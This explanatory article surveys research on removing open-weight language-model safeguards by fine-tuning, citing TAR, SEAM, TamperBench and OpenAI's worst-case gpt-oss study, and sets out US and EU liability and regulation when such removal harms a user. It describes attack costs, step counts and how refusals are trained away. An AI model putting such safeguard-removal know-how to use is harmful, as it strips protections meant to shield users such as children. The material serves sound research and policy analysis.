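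The durability study recommends that developers state exactly which kinds of tampering a safeguard resists, and does not conclude that the research is pointless. It compares this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites the durability study, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands.

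In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of testing to 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and selected the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that research groups had specially defended, one of them with TAR.

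Hossain and colleagues cited a review that found the same gap across the field. Papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Both figures can be accurate, because the number of steps is a poor measure of how good an attack is. A safeguard that survives one 5,000-step attack may still fail against a shorter one with better settings. Developers of defenses tend to run a fixed list of attacks and report the average, whereas outside testers look for the worst case. Two of the 28 attacks in the original TAR evaluation largely succeeded, but they had only a fourteenth of the weight in the reported average.

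In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav retested TAR alongside a newer method, SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM is closer to a literal self-destructing model, because its training makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities too. Simple attacks that required no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. TAR held up considerably better than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models against shorter simulated attacks than the original developers used, so the results may not carry over exactly to the original version.

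None of these outside tests covers the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. TamperBench can evaluate such models, but Hossain and colleagues concentrated on refusals. The 10,000-step figure therefore comes only from the team that built the models, though they fine-tuned for longer than in any comparable study they reviewed. There is good reason to expect filtering to last longer than the other methods, because the attacker has to teach the model something new rather than uncover what it already knows.

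The 10,000-step attack ran for about 17 hours on two high-end processors and probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is roughly a thousand times the $0.20 cost of the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many people could still afford it. The post also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes as models grow, so results from small models may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

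### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and test how dangerous the model would then be. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public documents gave no sign that developers of open-weight models were testing this comprehensively. The following month, OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm before its release. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology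 and cybersecurity.

The altered gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both areas. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and trailed it on the others. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model.

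Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Their comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because they had not fine-tuned the competing models for harm.

The gpt-oss study also complicates the case for filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been reduced. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset. But a developer's statement that it filtered its data is not very informative unless the developer also measures the effect.

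### The case for limits and the case for openness

The strongest argument for restricting releases is that nobody can take them back. Developers of leading closed models have warned that their systems may be approaching dangerous levels of capability, and Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind. A downloadable model could therefore soon offer the same dangerous help. Anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, and no vendor would be monitoring its use. If governments wait for evidence of serious harm before restricting releases, people will already have copies of the model.

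The opposing argument is that a government should restrict a release only for its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what closed models, earlier open models and other technology already make possible. The evidence from August 2025 suggests that gpt-oss added little danger. Restrictions would also take away benefits. People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their needs and study them without a vendor's permission, and much of the research on tamper resistance depends on that access. Henderson and colleagues objected that customers could also fine-tune most closed models, but that objection is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

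Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could produce a dangerous model without any single step looking significant. A fixed limit on what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards would help prevent this. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, comparing the altered model with existing models and with its own "High" threshold. The result applies only to gpt-oss, so a stronger open-weight release would need its own test.

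### US policy in late 2026

The US government has so far taken a lighter approach to open-weight models than to the most capable closed ones. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an executive order in June allowed the government to access certain models up to 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing those models. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt.

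Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, reported that the framework asks developers to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that submission is voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt, but could face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

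The exemption relies on the distinction between open and closed models, which the 2023 authors wanted policymakers to move beyond. The framework tests closed models, which vendors can still monitor and withdraw after release, and initially exempts open models, which nobody can recall. That may be reasonable while open models are less capable, but if the government notices a jump in capability only after release, it will be too late to withdraw the model.

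The exemption does not amount to strong official support for open models. In August, Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

Stricter control would also face practical limits. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only when applied at the right points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models. Businesses are lobbying to keep the models available. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had pointed to benefits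 across industries, including lower AI costs.

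## Who is responsible when fine-tuning removes a safeguard

Many companies that fine-tune a model did not build it and do not want to weaken its safeguards. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a chat model into a tutoring app for schools. The company trusts the original safeguards and takes no precautions of its own. Fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, as fine-tuning on ordinary data did in the 2023 experiments, and nobody notices. The app then gives a pupil harmful content unrelated to schoolwork, and the pupil gets hurt.

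In this example, the maker of the original model is the upstream developer and the tutoring company is the downstream developer. The 2023 authors thought it unclear whether either would be liable under the US law of the time. If anyone was liable, they wrote, fine-tuning might have broken the causal link between the upstream developer and the harm, provided the original model could not have been used for the harmful purpose without fine-tuning.

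If the link breaks, only the tutoring company is responsible for the injury. Jia and co-authors concluded that the company should not simply rely on the original safeguards but "must make the same safety investment as the original model". Henderson and colleagues also cited this liability risk in the policy brief as a reason to warn customers.

### Why liability was unclear in 2023

For the doubt about US law, the 2023 paper cites *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023), by Henderson and two other Stanford scholars, Hashimoto and Lemley. They found several obstacles for someone in the pupil's position.

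Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. It might cover a model that mostly repeats text from elsewhere, but it is less likely to apply the more a company relies on material written specially for the model. A tutoring company that trains a model on its own lesson dialogues would therefore have a weaker claim to protection.

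Without that immunity, the pupil could argue that the company was negligent. But US courts have been reluctant to award damages for injuries caused by words. One court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for describing a deadly mushroom as edible. Other courts have found liability for careless false statements, such as a school district's favorable references that helped an administrator get a job in which he assaulted a student. Criminal liability and some civil claims require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, and a model has no intentions.

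The three scholars also wrote that a court might treat a third party's change to the model as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the original developer of liability. The more the third party had modified the system, including by fine-tuning, the more sense they thought it made to hold that party liable. But they thought a negligence claim against the original developer might also be possible if the developer could have taken reasonable precautions against such changes.

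### Does fine-tuning break the causal link?

The condition that the original model could not have done the harm is hard to meet in full, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave some answers that got the worst score even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised their share nearly sixfold, so if pupils' questions resembled the benchmark, about five in six of the fine-tuned model's worst answers would be attributable to fine-tuning. A civil court usually asks what was more likely than not, so the pupil's lawyers could probably show that fine-tuning contributed to the injury. The upstream developer could still be liable, because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

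The 2023 findings weaken the argument further. In negligence law, a later act is less likely to relieve the first party of liability if that party could have foreseen it. A vendor that sells fine-tuning can foresee that customers will use it. Before October 2023, the vendor might still have said that it did not expect a harmless dataset to damage its safeguards, but the evidence has been public since then, and OpenAI had it even earlier.

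A warning would help the vendor's defense, because a customer who ignored it would carry more of the blame. But in the liability article, Henderson and colleagues worried that developers might respond to the threat of lawsuits with boilerplate disclaimers instead of making their systems safer. A notice that safeguards "may not be preserved" takes almost no effort to write, and a small school software company may not know what to do about it.

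The demand that the company match the original safety investment is also unrealistic if taken literally. According to Qi and colleagues, safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) pointed out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers often know little about how the original model was made. They may not realize that they have damaged its safeguards, and with only API access they may be unable to repair them.

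A more reasonable standard would be to test the model before and after fine-tuning and to filter its answers before pupils see them. Output filtering, one of the remedies in the policy brief, does not require access to the weights. The company could also check for dangers that matter especially to children, which a vendor's general tests may miss.

US law could discourage even this testing, because testing creates a record of what the company knew. The liability article warns that rules based on what developers know may reward them for not finding out whether their systems are unsafe. It proposes judging AI systems by whether the designers followed standard safety practices, and protecting those who did from liability. The proposal was for false speech, but a similar rule for fine-tuning would give the tutoring company a reason to test.

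### Three versions of the case

The case for holding the upstream developer responsible is strongest when a customer accidentally removes safeguards by fine-tuning through a closed API. The developer controls both the training and the finished model, and it probably knows much more about safety training than the customer does.

The upstream developer of an open-weight model could have foreseen the accidental loss of a safeguard, but it can do little to prevent that loss after release. The tutoring company has more control than an API customer. Williams and colleagues suggested that access to the weights may make the company better able to find and reduce the risks it has created.

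If the company removes the safeguards on purpose, perhaps because refusals annoy its users, the argument that it broke the causal link is much stronger. Deliberate removal also makes it easier to prove the state of mind that some claims require. But the upstream developer could still be accused of making removal too easy. An injured person has a reason to sue the developer, since whoever removed the safeguards may be impossible to find or have no money.

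### Compute and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers associated with the most advanced models. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

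The guidelines include a common approximation for a language model's training computation, *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For full fine-tuning of the same model, *P* cancels out, which leaves a comparison of the two amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens. Ten examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, come to 100,000 tokens:

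$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6P \times 10^{5}}{6P \times 2 \times 10^{12}} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

The fine-tuning job would have to be almost seven million times larger to reach one third of the original model's training computation. A single pass through 50,000 examples of the same length, roughly the number in Alpaca, would still be about 13,000 times too small. When the modifier cannot know or estimate the original computation, the guidelines instead set fixed limits of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ten examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one eight-millionth of the lower limit.

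Computation is a reasonable sign that someone has given a model substantial new abilities, but a poor sign of whether they have removed safeguards, because removing them takes so little training. The European Commission's general test does mention systemic risk, so in principle a small fine-tuning job that made a very capable model dangerous could count. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes crossing the one-third compute threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and it expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold.

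The tutoring company would therefore almost certainly not become a model provider, though it would keep any duties that apply to the app as an AI system. Even if it crossed the threshold, its duties as a provider would usually cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to assess and reduce that risk.

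The Commission justified the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably anticipate how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the original provider is more responsible for smaller modifications, which fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than the idea that modification breaks the causal link. The guidelines also leave open who counts as the modifier when a customer uses a fine-tuning API. It may be whoever controls the weights, which in this case is the vendor.

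The AI Act imposes something close to a duty to warn, because providers must inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. However, the Commission's list of what this documentation should contain does not specifically mention whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty, so a company that fine-tunes a small open model may not receive this documentation.

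The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026.

### Product liability in the EU from December 9

Compensation for the pupil falls outside the AI Act guidelines. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses it for products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The directive covers software and requires member states to make manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence.

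The tutoring company would be liable as a manufacturer even if it had not changed the model substantially, because it develops the app and sells it under its own name. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the needs of its intended users, here children. The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That argument would be difficult to make after 2023, because researchers had by then shown how to find the defect with a few hundred test questions.

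The pupil must have suffered damage that the directive covers, such as death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm. An upsetting answer alone would not be enough. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it, provided the pupil shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose relevant evidence, which might include safety tests from before and after fine-tuning.

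The upstream developer may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive's rule on substantial modification affects how easily the developer can avoid liability. Under that rule, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer of that product. According to DataGuidance, the same principles apply to modifications made through software.

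A vendor that runs a fine-tuning API itself modifies the model, so the change appears to be within its control. If so, it could not avoid liability by showing that the model was safe when first released. Its best defense may be that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. Courts would have to decide whether uploading a training dataset counts as giving instructions.

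Responsibility is harder to assign when the weights are open. The company changes the model on its own computers, but the directive's definition of the manufacturer's control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorizes or consents to. An open license gives general permission to modify the model, and the definition does not settle whether that counts as authorization or consent. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A free download can still be commercial, so a large company's release would not be exempt just because it is free.

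Whether a modification is substantial can also depend on what the manufacturer foresaw. Unless product safety rules already set a threshold, the modification must increase or alter the hazard, and it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Losing refusals clearly increases the hazard. But if the upstream developer had listed this loss as a risk, the change might not count as substantial, and the developer would find it harder to shift responsibility to the company. Read literally, the rule could give developers a reason to leave a well-known problem out of their assessments.

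When both companies are liable, the pupil can claim the full amount from either. The companies can divide the cost between themselves, but a contract between them cannot limit what the pupil recovers. If an outsider deliberately removed the safeguard, that would not reduce a manufacturer's liability for an injury to which a defect in its product also contributed. The European Union has moved away from the choice described in the 2023 paper, in which a break in the causal link could leave only the downstream developer to pay.

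### US laws and cases

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made some developers responsible for small modifications that other people made to their models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from these models and their derivatives, including copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, such as a copy fine-tuned on ten examples. But the bill dealt with mass casualties and similar disasters, and models used in school apps could easily have fallen below its size limit.

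California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for what customers do to a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small tutoring company would fall outside it.

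Another California law, AB 316, is closer to the pupil's case. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so they can still argue that the causal link was broken. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make a company that substantially modifies an AI product liable as if it had developed the product.

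US courts have also become more open to treating chatbots as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her teenage son's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether Google was liable. The case suggests that an upstream supplier cannot count on an early dismissal, although it did not concern lost safeguards.

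### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compared three options for the EU and UK. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, require upstream developers to reduce the risks from modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

Direct regulation would let an authority intervene when a modification is dangerous, and could give well-meaning companies guidance on what to do. It might require them to test a modified model, repair altered safeguards or report incidents. But there are thousands of downstream developers, from individuals to multinationals, and compliance would be hardest for the smallest. The three researchers would therefore limit regulation to developers who are likely to raise risk unacceptably and who can do something useful about it.

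The tutoring app shows how hard it is to draw that limit. A threshold based on computation or number of employees would not cover the company. A rule for developers who have reason to believe they have increased the risk could, but only if the company had been warned or had tested its model.

Upstream rules would suit the closed-API version of the case better. Williams and colleagues suggested that vendors could be required to check whether fine-tuning has compromised a model's safeguards, and to withdraw access if it has. This would give the job to the party with the most knowledge and control. However, vendors might respond by restricting harmless customization, and the approach would not work for open weights.

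Liability law can deal with harms that regulators did not predict, but it acts mainly after someone has been hurt. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from downstream modifications, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. They recommended voluntary guidance now for both upstream and downstream developers, and said that any new rules for upstream developers should include requirements about modification. They advised governments to add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.
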